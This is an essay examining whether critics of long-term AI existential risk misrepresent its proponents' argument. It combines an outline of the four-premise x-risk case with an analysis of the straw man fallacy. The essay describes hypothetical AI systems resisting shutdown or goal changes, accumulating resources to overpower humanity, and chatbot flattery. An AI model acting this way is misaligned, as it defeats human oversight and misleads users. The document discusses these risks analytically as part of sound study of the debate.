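# Do Critics of Long-Term AI Risk Attack a Straw Man?

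## What do people who warn of long-term AI risk claim?

Long-term AI risk is the possibility that AI systems much more capable than today's will kill humanity or permanently take away its control of its future. The best-known proponents of taking it seriously include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Critics dispute their claims, their reasoning or their priorities. Proponents often reply that these critics attack a straw man, a distorted version of the position. Whether that reply is fair in a given case depends on what the proponents said and which parts of it their conclusions rest on.

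### The argument in four premises

A convenient record of the argument's standard form comes from somebody with doubts about it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set down the case for existential risk ("x-risk") as she had picked it up from reading and from "countless conversations", so that she could list the holes in it. With her opening "if" turned into a premise of its own, it runs roughly like this:

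1. People will build AI systems more capable than any human being.
2. Those systems will pursue goals.
3. Their goals will differ from what people want, by enough to bring them into conflict with human survival or human control.
4. Systems with such goals will be able to overpower humanity.

If all four hold, humanity probably dies or loses its say over the future.

The fullest recent statement is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, identifies five premises in the book, three explicit and two mostly unargued. Three match Grace's outline: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and nobody will soon be able to build one that lacks long-term goals. A reader could accept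 all of Grace's outline but reject the other two premises: that all existing plans to prevent the disaster will fail, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

**Premise 1** depends on how capable an AI system must be to count. Proponents usually mean superintelligence, which *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community can do much that no individual can, but it does not qualify either because it is not a single intellect; Bostrom notes that you cannot have a conversation with it. Grace sets a much lower threshold of systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable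 human", which makes premise 1 easier to believe but premise 4 harder to believe.

Proponents can point to people who say they are trying to build superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that it was "now in sight". The reviewer in The Argument guessed at the time that the leading companies would end up with systems superintelligent in some respects and well short of it in others. Someone who expects this can accept the book's title, which is a conditional, while doubting that its condition will be met.

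**Premise 2** uses "goal" in a minimal sense. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the book's online supplement, under *Resources for Chapter 3*, that when they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean that it reliably steers events toward certain outcomes and works around obstacles. A chess program "wants" to win in this sense, whether or not it has conscious experience.

Grace lists three reasons to expect goal-directed systems. First, customers will pay for a machine that can take an objective and see it through. Second, training may produce such systems even where nobody planned to make one. Third, according to "coherence arguments", an agent with inconsistent preferences works against itself, so it has some reason to become more consistent. She doubts that these pressures all lead to the same kind of system. A household robot that follows a huge number of if-then rules might tidy a house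 very well without searching for new ways to tidy it, let alone trying to control the neighbourhood. The case for risk also requires goals that reach far into the future. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no use for a plan to accumulate resources over decades. The reviewer in The Argument thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book comes from people who imagine a much better ChatGPT and see no reason why it should have long-term aims at all.

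**Premise 3** is about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. Small examples already exist. OpenAI wanted a chatbot that people would like using, and has had to keep adjusting ChatGPT's tendency to flatter them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the older example of King Midas, borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Midas got the golden touch he wished for, and then could not eat, because he had stated his wish badly. Grace's outline adds a second kind of failure, in which the designers choose an acceptable goal but training instills a different one.

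Proponents argue that even a very intelligent system might keep a silly or cruel goal. They base this on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) formulated in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. For example, a mind could use that skill to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

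Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses a thought experiment to argue that an intelligent mind could have making paperclips as its goal. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. So an intelligent mind can do the necessary reasoning, and some other possible mind could do the same reasoning without payment because it wanted paperclips for their own sake.

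The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, not which ones engineers will produce. Bostrom warns in a footnote against reading it as a claim about how easy it would be to build in any particular goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the warning in *Orthogonality*. On this view, a kind superintelligence is as possible as one that counts grains of sand, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee kindness.

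Premise 3 therefore needs other support, and here proponents do make claims about engineering. Bostrom thought it "probably technically easier" to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one with human values. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network bit by bit during training, readily produces only preferences that are complicated, strange and unintended. Grace is less sure. She notes that AI systems learned what human faces look like from examples, and the faces they generate usually have noses. If they learn values about as well, the remaining error might be tolerable. Nobody knows how small the error would have to be, so she calls this a quantitative question that the standard argument leaves open.

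People who warn of long-term AI risk use instrumental convergence to explain why a wrong goal could be dangerous even if it sounds harmless. This is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. Bostrom's 2012 paper lists five: continued existence, unchanged goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine devoted to calculating pi would produce more digits with more computers and none if somebody switched it off, so it has reason to acquire computers and avoid being switched off.

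These are reasons rather than urges. Bostrom compares them to the reasons for filing a tax return, which people with all kinds of ambitions find useful although nobody has a drive to do it. The difficulty of acting on a reason can also outweigh it. Grace remarks that controlling the universe would, strictly speaking, help her find romance, but that the idea is still laughable because taking over the universe is so hard. It might be easier for AI systems. Whether it would be easy enough to turn a laughable plan into the obvious one is again a matter of degree, and the thesis alone does not settle it.

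**Premise 4** has a fast version and a slow version, and only one needs to be true. In the fast version, a system gains decisive technology, perhaps by repeatedly improving its own design. In the slow version, AI systems gather money and influence until people no longer decide very much. Swoboda and colleagues' restatement of the argument includes rapid self-improvement as a separate step, but Grace's outline doesn't require it.

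Yudkowsky and Soares compare the danger to a modern military fighting an army of the 1800s, which it would easily defeat. The reviewer in The Argument prefers the example of a five-year-old with glue all over both hands who cannot imagine how anybody found out. Grace replies to such comparisons that people are powerful mainly because they share and store up what they learn. Even with the help of the brilliant scientist John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. This seems a good objection to the idea that one system slightly cleverer than von Neumann would quickly take over. It is much weaker against the idea that a very large number of such systems could do so by working together, as she acknowledges, or that a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could.

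### The paperclip maximiser

The most famous illustration of these claims is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. In Bostrom's 2003 version, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a bad mistake in designing the goal system. The machine resists any attempt to change its goal and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

The example combines the two theses. Orthogonality allows an intelligent machine to have such a dull goal, and instrumental convergence explains why that goal would be a threat. It also explains why asking for only a few paperclips would not reliably remove the threat. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32. After making them, it could keep using resources to check the count again and again, as long as checking did not require giving up anything it valued more.

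The paperclip maximiser works as a counterexample to the claim that "anything that clever would have sensible goals". It was never much of a forecast. According to the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, paperclips were chosen partly because nobody was likely to build such a machine. Proponents have not agreed on the story's lesson either. The same entry reports that many people took it to be about an AI that somebody had instructed to make paperclips, while Yudkowsky says he meant that people would give an AI some other goal and its internal workings would settle on something that looks arbitrary to us. Both readings show what a mistake could lead to, but not how probable the mistake is. The thought experiment therefore doesn't refute the essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible in principle but denies that realistic training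 and competition would tend to produce one.

### Possible, likely, and what to do about it

Three different conclusions go under the heading of AI risk, and they do not need the same support.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe is possible | The four premises could all be true together |
| Catastrophe is likely | The four premises are probably all true together |
| Governments should adopt a given policy | Some probability of catastrophe, plus judgements about what the policy would achieve, what it would cost and whose interests count |

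The step from the first row to the second is larger than it looks. If someone gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. At 95 percent each it is about 81 percent, and at 50 percent each about 6 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how people who find every premise plausible can reach very different estimates for all four together. They also show why the orthogonality thesis is not enough on its own, since it helps to establish that premise 3 could be true but adds very little to the estimated probability that it is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that proponents slide between those two uses.

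Proponents' views span this range. Yudkowsky and Soares consider disaster close to certain if anybody builds superintelligence with current methods. Grace ends her list of gaps by calling the risk "a reasonable concern", but she does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts much of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, including that AI systems may have a tangle of alien drives. But he argues that such an AI could still be safe if those drives reliably led it to follow instructions and turn down chances to go rogue. He considers this an easier target than giving an AI long-term aims we would be happy to see it pursue without limit, though he still thinks relying on it in systems smarter than we are would be extremely dangerous. A review at Lawfare finds the book's thesis unproven because it depends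 on questions the book does not settle, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would win.

Policy raises questions that the four premises don't address. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, enforced like the treaties against nuclear proliferation. Others who share much of their worry prefer audits, monitoring and more research. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, describes a split between MIRI and these "incrementalists". In his account, both sides are sincere, and each believes its own message is also better public relations.

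Bostrom did as much as anyone to set out the premises, but he uses them to support a quite different policy. In 2003 he concluded that humanity should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect us from other dangers such as weapons built with nanotechnology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's post on the paper (2026), the best course for many settings of his models is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who fears dying in an AI catastrophe before the age of 65, calls this sort of position "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

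The disagreement is largely about values, so two people could agree on the probability of disaster and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Bostrom's paper counts the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will die of something if nothing changes, though he says in the online version that a full answer would have to weigh other important factors. According to The Argument, Yudkowsky compares the situation to an aircraft with an even chance of crashing, which you would ground first and test afterwards. That is plainly right for aircraft, where passengers lose little by waiting, but in Bostrom's view people are dying during the wait.

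### What the argument leaves out

None of the argument's premises requires an AI to hate anyone. *But why would the AI kill us?* opens its explanation with Yudkowsky's often-quoted line that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and that your atoms have other uses. Soares similarly told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if powerful systems do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In the supplement's *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, although it would support their conclusion.

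On the same page, they reject the idea of a machine that keeps making mistakes because it has misunderstood its orders. They think a system good at predicting the world would know what its operators meant, but they worry that it would not care.

The argument does not depend on AI being conscious either. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would probably not have subjective experience, and add in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* that this guess is unimportant to their argument. Nor does the argument depend on a particular account of how the catastrophe would happen. Their book tells a story in which an AI releases a virus that seems mild but later causes cancers, and they carefully explain that the story is not a prediction. The four premises concern systems that act on their own aims. A terrorist who used an obedient AI to design a pathogen might also kill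 a great many people, but Swoboda and colleagues rightly treat that as a separate route to disaster, with different assumptions about what the AI must be able to do.

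## What makes an argument a straw man?

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that AI systems will act out of revenge, so a critic who objected that machines cannot bear a grudge would misdescribe their position. Whether the objection is a straw man also depends on how the critic uses the misdescription and whether the objection would work without it.

Walton (1996), in *The straw man fallacy*, analyses the straw man as misrepresenting someone's commitments in order to refute that person's argument. A commitment is a claim that a speaker can fairly be held to, because they stated it or because what they stated implies it. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, identify the same two elements, a function (refuting) and a form (misrepresenting). Aristotle expected a serious debater to represent other people's views faithfully, but Walton found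 no logic textbook that listed the fallacy before Stuart Chase's *Guides to Straight Thinking* of 1956.

Walton builds on three conditions from the logicians Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair. A critic attributes a position to an opponent, the opponent's real position is a different one, and the critic attacks the first as though the opponent held it. It helps to split the last of these in two. Call the claim under attack Q and the opponent's real claim P. The charge of attacking a straw man then holds if four conditions do:

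1. Attribution: the critic presents Q as the opponent's claim.
2. Mismatch: the opponent is committed to P, not Q.
3. Dependence: the objection works against Q but not against P.
4. Overreach: the critic concludes that P is refuted.

Dependence is the only condition that Johnson and Blair leave out. It is included here because Walton's main complaint about straw men is that they leave the opponent's real position unchallenged. If the objection also damages that position, the complaint no longer applies.

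Some theorists would not require overreach. Van Laar (2007), in *I Suppose You Meant to Say*, works in a tradition that faults a critic even for voicing doubt about a distorted claim. Walton reserves the term "straw man" for misrepresentations that somebody uses to refute or criticise an argument. His usage fits the dispute over AI better, since proponents complain not only that critics describe the argument badly but also that they think they have refuted it.

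### A dialogue about job interviews

*Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) illustrates the ordinary straw man with a conversation about the American Philosophical Association's Eastern meeting, which hosted job interviews that candidates could hardly avoid. Philo says that many people want the association to amend this system because it is expensive, inconvenient and stressful. Sophia replies that completely abandoning the system is hardly desirable, so the association should reject their suggestions.

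Here P is "amend the system" and Q is "abandon the system". People suggested P, but Sophia responds as if they had suggested Q. She doesn't explain what is wrong with Q, but suppose her reason is that small departments would have no affordable way to meet candidates. That would be a reason to keep some system, but not a reason to reject moving the interviews to a cheaper city. She still rejects the suggestions, so all four conditions hold.

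Changing one detail at a time makes the charge fail in four different ways.

| What changes | Condition that fails | What is left of the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia asks whether Philo means abandoning the system, and says why she would oppose that | Attribution | Nothing. Philo can simply answer no |
| The people Philo is reporting had called for an end to the interviews, and Philo softened their words | Mismatch | Nothing against Sophia. Philo misreported them |
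| Sophia's reason is a contract that forbids any change for five years | Dependence | Sophia used the wrong word, but her objection still stands |
| Sophia argues against abandoning the system and adds that she is open to smaller changes | Overreach | She answered a proposal nobody made, but left the real one alone |

In the contract case, Philo can correctly say that nobody proposed abandoning anything, but this helps her very little because it doesn't address the contract, which also rules out amendments. A simple way to check for dependence is to replace the misstated claim in the critic's objection with the opponent's real one and see whether the objection still works.

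Suppose a critic of AI risk writes that proponents are certain of doom, and then objects that nobody has shown why an AI system would have long-term goals. Katja Grace, who calls the risk "a reasonable concern", could fairly reply that she isn't certain of doom. But the objection challenges the premise that AI systems will pursue goals, and even someone who put the risk at 5 percent would need to answer it.

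Mismatch is usually the hardest condition to establish. Walton insists that commitment depends on what the opponent said, with what qualifications and in what sort of conversation, not on what they privately believed. The best evidence is therefore their exact words in context. An opponent who is present has special authority about what they think now, but they remain committed to what they said earlier. Where the record is ambiguous, Walton recommends a conditional verdict that states which readings of the opponent's words would make the criticism a straw man.

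This is even harder with general positions. Feminism, evolutionary theory and the case for long-term AI risk each have many defenders and no single official text, so a reader has to rely on background knowledge to say what the position is. That is one reason an outline such as Grace's is useful to both sides.

A critic can also keep a claim's subject but get its strength wrong. Walton describes a common case in which an arguer leaves a premise unstated and the critic fills it in with "all" where the arguer would have said "generally". The orthogonality thesis, which is about the minds that could exist, is easy to distort in this way. Someone who attacks it as a forecast that AI systems will have more or less random goals has turned "could" into "will". That does not misrepresent a proponent who has made the same change, however, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses some proponents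 of making it.

### Weak men and hollow men

Sophia changed what people had suggested, but a critic can also mislead an audience while quoting opponents word for word. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin 2006) added this second form, now known as the weak man, to the textbook one. In a weak man argument, the critic refutes a real but poor or unrepresentative version of a position and treats the whole side as refuted.

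*Don't Feed The Trolls* uses an example about local food. Serenity gives three reasons for preferring it: it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, it travels a shorter distance, and it supports local farming economies. Archer replies that the fuel saved on transport is trivial and dismisses the whole movement as "loco". He may well be right about the fuel, and he doesn't misquote Serenity, since she did give that reason.

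The mismatch is between the one reason Archer refuted and the whole case he lets it stand for. Aikin and Casey, in a 2011 paper quoted at length in *Reformulating the climate change debate* (Wackers, 2015), explain how a critic can do this without saying anything false. A critic who answers one argument and doesn't mention the others implies that the others are not worth answering. In effect, Q becomes a claim about the debate, namely that the other side has no better argument.

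This means the charge depends on how the opponent's reasons fit together. Serenity's three reasons each support her conclusion separately, so if she loses one, she still has two. The standard case for AI risk needs all four of its premises, so a critic who refutes only the weakest has refuted the argument, and proponents cannot fairly answer that the critic ignored the other three. They can fairly make that complaint when several separate reasons support a single premise. For example, Grace gives several reasons to expect AI systems with goals, and an objection to the coherence arguments does not affect those based on commercial demand and the accidents of training.

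A weak man can also be a person. In another pattern that Wackers reports, one member of a group argues well, a second garbles the same arguments, and a third remembers only one of them and gets it wrong. A critic who wants an easy win can answer only the second and third members and claim to have defeated the group. The critic doesn't have to distort the arguments, because those members already have.

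Critics may also assemble a weak position from parts that different people really hold. Walton credits the Victorian logician Augustus De Morgan with noticing this trick, in which a critic takes one premise from some members of a party and another premise from others, then attributes the resulting conclusion to all of them. Combining Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster with Bostrom's 2003 call for superintelligence as soon as possible makes proponents appear to be hurrying to build a machine that they expect to kill them. But Yudkowsky and Soares oppose hurrying, and Bostrom's argument does not assume that disaster is nearly certain.

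In the third form, the hollow man, the critic refutes a position that no identifiable person holds. Wackers writes that Aikin and Casey distinguish a milder and a more extreme variety. In the milder one, the critic attributes an invented view to a real group. In the extreme one, the critic invents the opponents as well, often with a phrase such as "some say". One of the thesis's examples is George W. Bush's remark about the war in Iraq that a lot of people don't believe people with a different skin colour can govern themselves. Bush added "I reject that strongly", but named no one who held the view.

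In a hollow man, the critic attributes Q to a group in which nobody holds it, so there is no named opponent whose actual position P can be compared with Q. Proving the charge requires searching through what the group has said and failing to find Q. This is hard to do, while the charge is easy to refute, because a single identifiable person who holds Q disproves it. The critic might still be guilty of a weak man if that person is unrepresentative. Proponents who say that critics are refuting "an argument nobody made" are, taken literally, alleging a hollow man. That charge is risky on a subject that so many people discuss in public, because somebody has probably defended almost any view.

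The forms are not sharply distinct. In Walton's first example, Arlene tells Bob, a moderate environmentalist, that "people like you" want to return the planet to a pristine state, and that Bob is therefore committed to abolishing private property and industry. Walton treats this as an exaggeration of Bob's position. Wackers classifies it as a hollow man, apparently because Arlene takes the view from a group she has put Bob into. Either way, Arlene has refuted something Bob didn't say.

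### Moves that only look like straw men

Arlene's "therefore" points to a difficulty. Critics often have good reason to discuss a claim that their opponent never stated, because it follows from one that the opponent did state. Walton calls drawing negative implications from an opponent's position "inherently reasonable", and it would be hard to argue with anybody if it were not. But a stated claim, P, usually implies the unstated claim, Q, only when combined with a further premise, R. If Q is false, then P and R cannot both be true. The critic can conclude that P is false only if R is true, and can hold the opponent to Q only if the opponent accepts R.

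Suppose a critic says that anyone who sees a serious chance of AI catastrophe must support a worldwide ban, and then attacks the ban. The missing premise is that a serious chance of catastrophe outweighs whatever people would gain by going ahead. Bostrom denies this premise, so the objection does not apply to his position. Yudkowsky and Soares do call for a ban, so it is fair to challenge them on it.

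Van Laar lists eight ways in which a critic may restate a claim, several of which change its content. If someone says that Bob is Ann's brother, you might ask why they think Bob has any family, which is a consequence of the claim. If they say only that Bob and Ann are related, you might ask why they think the two are brother and sister, which is a much stronger claim. Van Laar allows both kinds of restatement on three conditions. The critic must make clear that the new wording is a proposal, which the other person may reject. The critic should not propose it if the other person will obviously refuse. And the critic must not pass off one kind of change as another, for example by presenting a disputed consequence as something the other person has already conceded.

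*Reductio ad absurdum* is a special case of drawing out implications. The critic assumes P for the sake of argument and derives something that the opponent will agree is false. Sophia could fairly have pointed out that every job interview is stressful and costs somebody money, so if stress and expense are enough to condemn the present system, they are enough to condemn all interviews, which Philo doesn't want. Philo couldn't answer this by saying that she never proposed abolishing interviews, because the argument relies on her not wanting to. She would have to find the faulty step, perhaps by saying that the present stress and expense are excessive and that she doesn't object to moderate amounts.

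An inaccurate simplification can be harmless. *Don't Feed The Trolls* mentions a music teacher who tells a student that their playing sounds like a tortured cat, and logic textbook exercises containing arguments that few sensible people would make. Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, asks whether teachers commit the weak man fallacy when they choose a feeble opponent for class. Aikin and Casey think such choices can be innocent, because a teacher may want an example that is easy to follow and have no interest in declaring a winner.

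In practice, a simplified version of an argument is a straw man if the omitted detail would have answered the objection. Long-term AI risk includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction, but critics often shorten this to "AI will kill everyone". This shorthand is harmless if the objection is that AI systems will never be able to outwit us. But it creates a straw man if the objection is that a few thousand people would survive on remote islands, because proponents also worry about survivors having no say over the future.

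Answering one named person is not a straw man either. The Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* finds the book's thesis unproven. Someone with a more moderate view cannot object that the reviewer should have discussed theirs instead. That complaint would be reasonable only if the reviewer had concluded from the book's failure that nobody has a good case. In another of Aikin and Casey's dialogues, Angelina mentions a blogger who argued that if gay people could marry, nothing would stop him from marrying his box turtle. She calls this argument particularly bad, but doesn't suggest that other opponents of gay marriage have nothing better.

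### Where the fault lies

Unlike some fallacies, a straw man can't be identified from the argument alone. By contrast, "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" is a bad argument whatever the weather and whoever makes it. Aikin and Casey (2022), in *Straw Man Arguments*, hold that straw men have no logical form of their own because they are a faulty kind of meta-argument, an argument about arguments. Sophia's case against abandoning the interviews may be excellent, but her assumption about what people had suggested is wrong.

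Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, similarly observes that nothing the critic says need be fallacious by itself, and that the problem appears only when the criticism is compared with a more accurate account of what the other person said. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, point out that the only way to detect a straw man is to know the correct representation. Someone who has read an attack on Bostrom but nothing by Bostrom therefore cannot tell whether the attack is fair.

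Theorists differ over what makes the misrepresentation a fault. For Walton, it defeats the purpose of the discussion, because two people cannot settle a disagreement if one of them is arguing against a position the other doesn't hold. *Don't Feed The Trolls* locates the fault in critics' use of the distortion to end the argument too early and to make the opponent look unworthy of a hearing. Ending the argument too early is very close to overreach. Disparaging the opponent seems less essential, since Sophia could have been courteous to Philo and still have left the real proposal unanswered.

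Stevens says that a straw man can be intentional, negligent or innocent, and gives an example in which nobody is lying. In the early 1970s, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, a woman called Susan leaves her job because of it. Her elderly father, who depends on her income, asks her why. She has no words for what happened, so her account is confused. He answers that there are annoying people at every job, and the next day she begs for her job back. His answer is true, and it would be a good one to give somebody who had quit because of annoying colleagues. He probably lacks the concept of sexual harassment as much as she does, but he has still refuted a reason that was not hers.

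A critic can therefore attack a straw man without lying. The critic may have read a poor summary or misunderstood an ambiguous sentence. Proponents who accuse the critic of bad faith need evidence beyond the misrepresentation itself.

Susan's case is also unusual because she, not Philo, is the one taken in. Philo knows what she told Sophia, so a distorted version of it is unlikely to change her mind. Aikin and Casey therefore think that straw men are usually meant for an audience of onlookers. In a passage from their 2011 paper that Wackers quotes, they describe many straw men as "theater" for people who already agree with the speaker. In an experiment that Wackers cites, audiences who looked closely at both sides seemed harder to persuade. But an audience can only do this if it has access to both sides, so a straw man works best when the person it misrepresents isn't there to object.

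Most public argument about AI risk takes place in newspaper columns, podcasts and book reviews, where much of the audience has not read the people under discussion. A misdescription of Grace's views that she would correct within seconds in conversation can go uncorrected for years in an essay about her.

Stevens thinks the usual focus on onlookers overlooks some victims. A second example is people who once worked out the reasons for their view but have since forgotten some of them, and so may fall for a straw man of it. This could easily happen with a long argument such as the one for AI risk. Somebody who followed it carefully years ago, and now remembers little more than the conclusion and the paperclip example, might accept a critic's version as the argument that had convinced them. They would then give up their view for a bad reason, and might find it harder to recall the good reason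 they once had.

### What follows if the charge holds

If all four conditions hold, P has not been refuted, but that does not make P true or even probable. Sophia's mistake does not show that the association should amend its interviews, and every amendment anyone has thought of might make them worse.

Concluding that P is true because a critic argued badly against it is a fallacy, usually called the argument from fallacy. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, so P may be false even if the critic's argument fails. The mistake would be easy to make in Wackers's thesis, which examines whether a 2009 report by climate sceptics used straw men against the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. But Wackers states that no conclusion follows about whether the panel is right. The evidence on whether human activity is warming the planet comes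 from temperature records and physics, which don't depend on how accurately sceptics quote the panel.

When a reader learns that an objection is a straw man, their confidence in the original argument should return to roughly what it was before they read the objection. Suppose a reader gives each of the four premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, which puts the whole argument at about 41 percent. They then read an objection to the third premise and lower that premise to 50 percent, which brings the total down to about 26 percent. If they later discover that the objection was aimed at something proponents never claimed, they should go back to 41 percent. The discovery gives them no reason to raise the third premise to 95 percent, which would take the total to about 49 percent.

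If able critics had searched hard for a good objection over many years and produced only straw men, however, that would be some evidence that good objections are scarce. This holds only if the sample of objections is fair, and a fair sample would include Grace's list of gaps in the argument. A proponent who collects the silliest things critics have written, refutes them and concludes that the sceptics have no case is attacking a weak man.

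## How accurate must a critic's restatement be?

Critics rarely repeat an argument word for word, and nearly every restatement changes something. Sophia's change from "amend" to "abandon" was easy to spot, but it is usually harder to tell whether a restatement matches the original, because the speaker's own words can be read in more than one way.

### Why the original is hard to pin down

Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity* (2012) gives the example "Don't trust him, he's a liar". If "liar" means someone who has lied at least once, the claim is easy to prove, but it is a poor reason for distrust because it applies to almost everybody. If it means a habitual liar, it is a good reason, but the speaker needs much more evidence. A critic has to choose a reading before objecting, and the speaker may complain about either choice.

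The speaker has also left out the premise that connects lying with distrust. A critic could supply "Nobody should trust a habitual liar," which the speaker never said but could hardly disown. If the critic instead supplied "Nobody should trust anyone who has ever lied," the speaker could reject it at once. Lewiński reports an objection by Walton and Chris Reed that even critics who fill the gap generously often supply a premise the speaker never endorsed, which is a straw man of sorts.

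Even a close paraphrase can distort an argument. In *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, Lewiński (2020) borrows an example from other researchers. Barbara says that society should give young parents more support because having a child brings a lot of financial charges. "Parents are under economic pressure" is a fair restatement of her reason. "Having a child means financial ruin" exaggerates it, and "It is only about the money" draws an inference from her silence about everything else. Lewiński points out that we can sort these restatements without knowing what Barbara privately thinks.

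Asking the speaker what they meant doesn't always help. Lewiński imagines a speaker whose argument is ambiguous. A critic proposes a reading that defeats it, and the speaker improvises a clarification that is still vague. Then a bystander offers a version that works, and the speaker gratefully says that this was the idea all along. There are now four candidates for the "real" argument. Lewiński proposes going by the speaker's public commitments.

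*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't lay out their premises cleanly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes a reply hard to write. If so, the two share the blame for some inaccurate replies. But the essay still summarises the book's central thesis recognisably, so the difficulty lies more in restating the reasons for it.

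### Charity to whom?

The usual advice for such cases is the principle of charity, which says that readers should interpret an unclear argument in the most reasonable of its plausible senses. Stevens, in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* (2025), adds that the principle applies even when a less flattering reading came to mind first. The philosopher Michael Scriven defended it in 1976 on the grounds that critics ought to be fair and that an unfair reading wastes effort, since the speaker can escape the objection by slightly rewording the argument. Ralph Johnson agreed that critics should give the benefit of the doubt, but thought Scriven's version went too far and had them repairing bad reasoning that they ought to expose.

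Lewiński has a more basic objection, which is that being charitable to one side of an argument can mean being uncharitable to the other. This is the paradox in Lewiński's title. Suppose a student says the weekend wasn't so bad because "some of us" got into a sold-out concert, when exactly one person did. The claim is true in logic, where "some" can mean "at least one", but in ordinary conversation "some of us" suggests three or more, so a friend who objects is also right. If a referee adopts the student's reading, the friend's objection becomes a straw man, and if the referee adopts the friend's reading, the student's claim becomes false.

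His solution requires a critic in a debate to use a plausible reading of the opponent's words, but lets the critic choose whichever plausible reading is easiest to refute. Only someone judging the exchange has a duty to be charitable, and only as a last resort. If the words have one clear meaning, the judge should use it, and otherwise should use a reading both parties will accept. If the parties are unavailable, perhaps because one of them is dead, the judge should look for a reading that is fair to both.

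When all this fails, whom the judge should favour depends on the setting. In a classroom, it should be the person making the argument. In peer review or a criminal prosecution, it should be the doubter, because the person with something to prove is responsible for saying it clearly. Lewiński also distrusts vagueness itself, because a speaker may use it to suggest a strong claim to the audience while keeping a weak one to defend against critics.

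In his 2020 paper, Lewiński extends this to words with no settled meaning. An applicant to be head of department says he has written "a number of books". A committee member can find only one. The applicant is also counting co-authored books, a book that a publisher has accepted, and a manuscript he is about to submit. The committee member thinks it absurd to mention a manuscript. Lewiński thinks neither has misrepresented anything, because "book" has no fixed meaning that would settle the matter. They are really arguing about which meaning a hiring committee should use, which is a sensible thing to argue about.

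A critic's restatement can depart only so far from the original claim. If one diner calls the food "bland" and another replies that it wasn't "inedible", the reply is a straw man, because "bland" can't reasonably be stretched to mean "inedible". The precision required also depends on the setting. Lewiński expects precise language and tough criticism in a criminal trial, looser language but equally tough criticism in a political debate, and leniency about both at a family dinner.

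This seems right about a live exchange, where the student can immediately answer "I only meant one of us." It is less convincing for a newspaper column or a book review, where the critic also acts as the judge. A critic who attacks the easiest reading and then announces that the argument has failed is claiming more than that choice justifies. The critic can easily avoid this by naming the reading under attack. "If proponents mean that AI systems will certainly seek power, they are wrong" is fair even if most proponents mean something weaker.

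### Steelmen and iron men

A charitable reading is limited to what the speaker could plausibly have meant. A steelman is the strongest version of an opponent's argument that the critic can construct, and it may be stronger than anything the opponent said. *Don’t Feed The Trolls* gives several reasons for building one. The best opponent is the most useful for finding the truth, and we may have to invent one if none exists. Steelmanning also helps people whose interests usually go unheard, and it can show students how to improve a half-formed thought.

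But Aikin and Casey argue in the same paper that improving someone's argument can mislead as much as distorting it, and they call a misleading improvement an "iron man". Their main example comes from a 2012 television interview in which Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor about Ronald Reagan's tax increases. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall when Reagan left office than when he arrived. That claim is much better than the one Cantor made, and crediting him with it made Stahl's correct objection look like a mistake.

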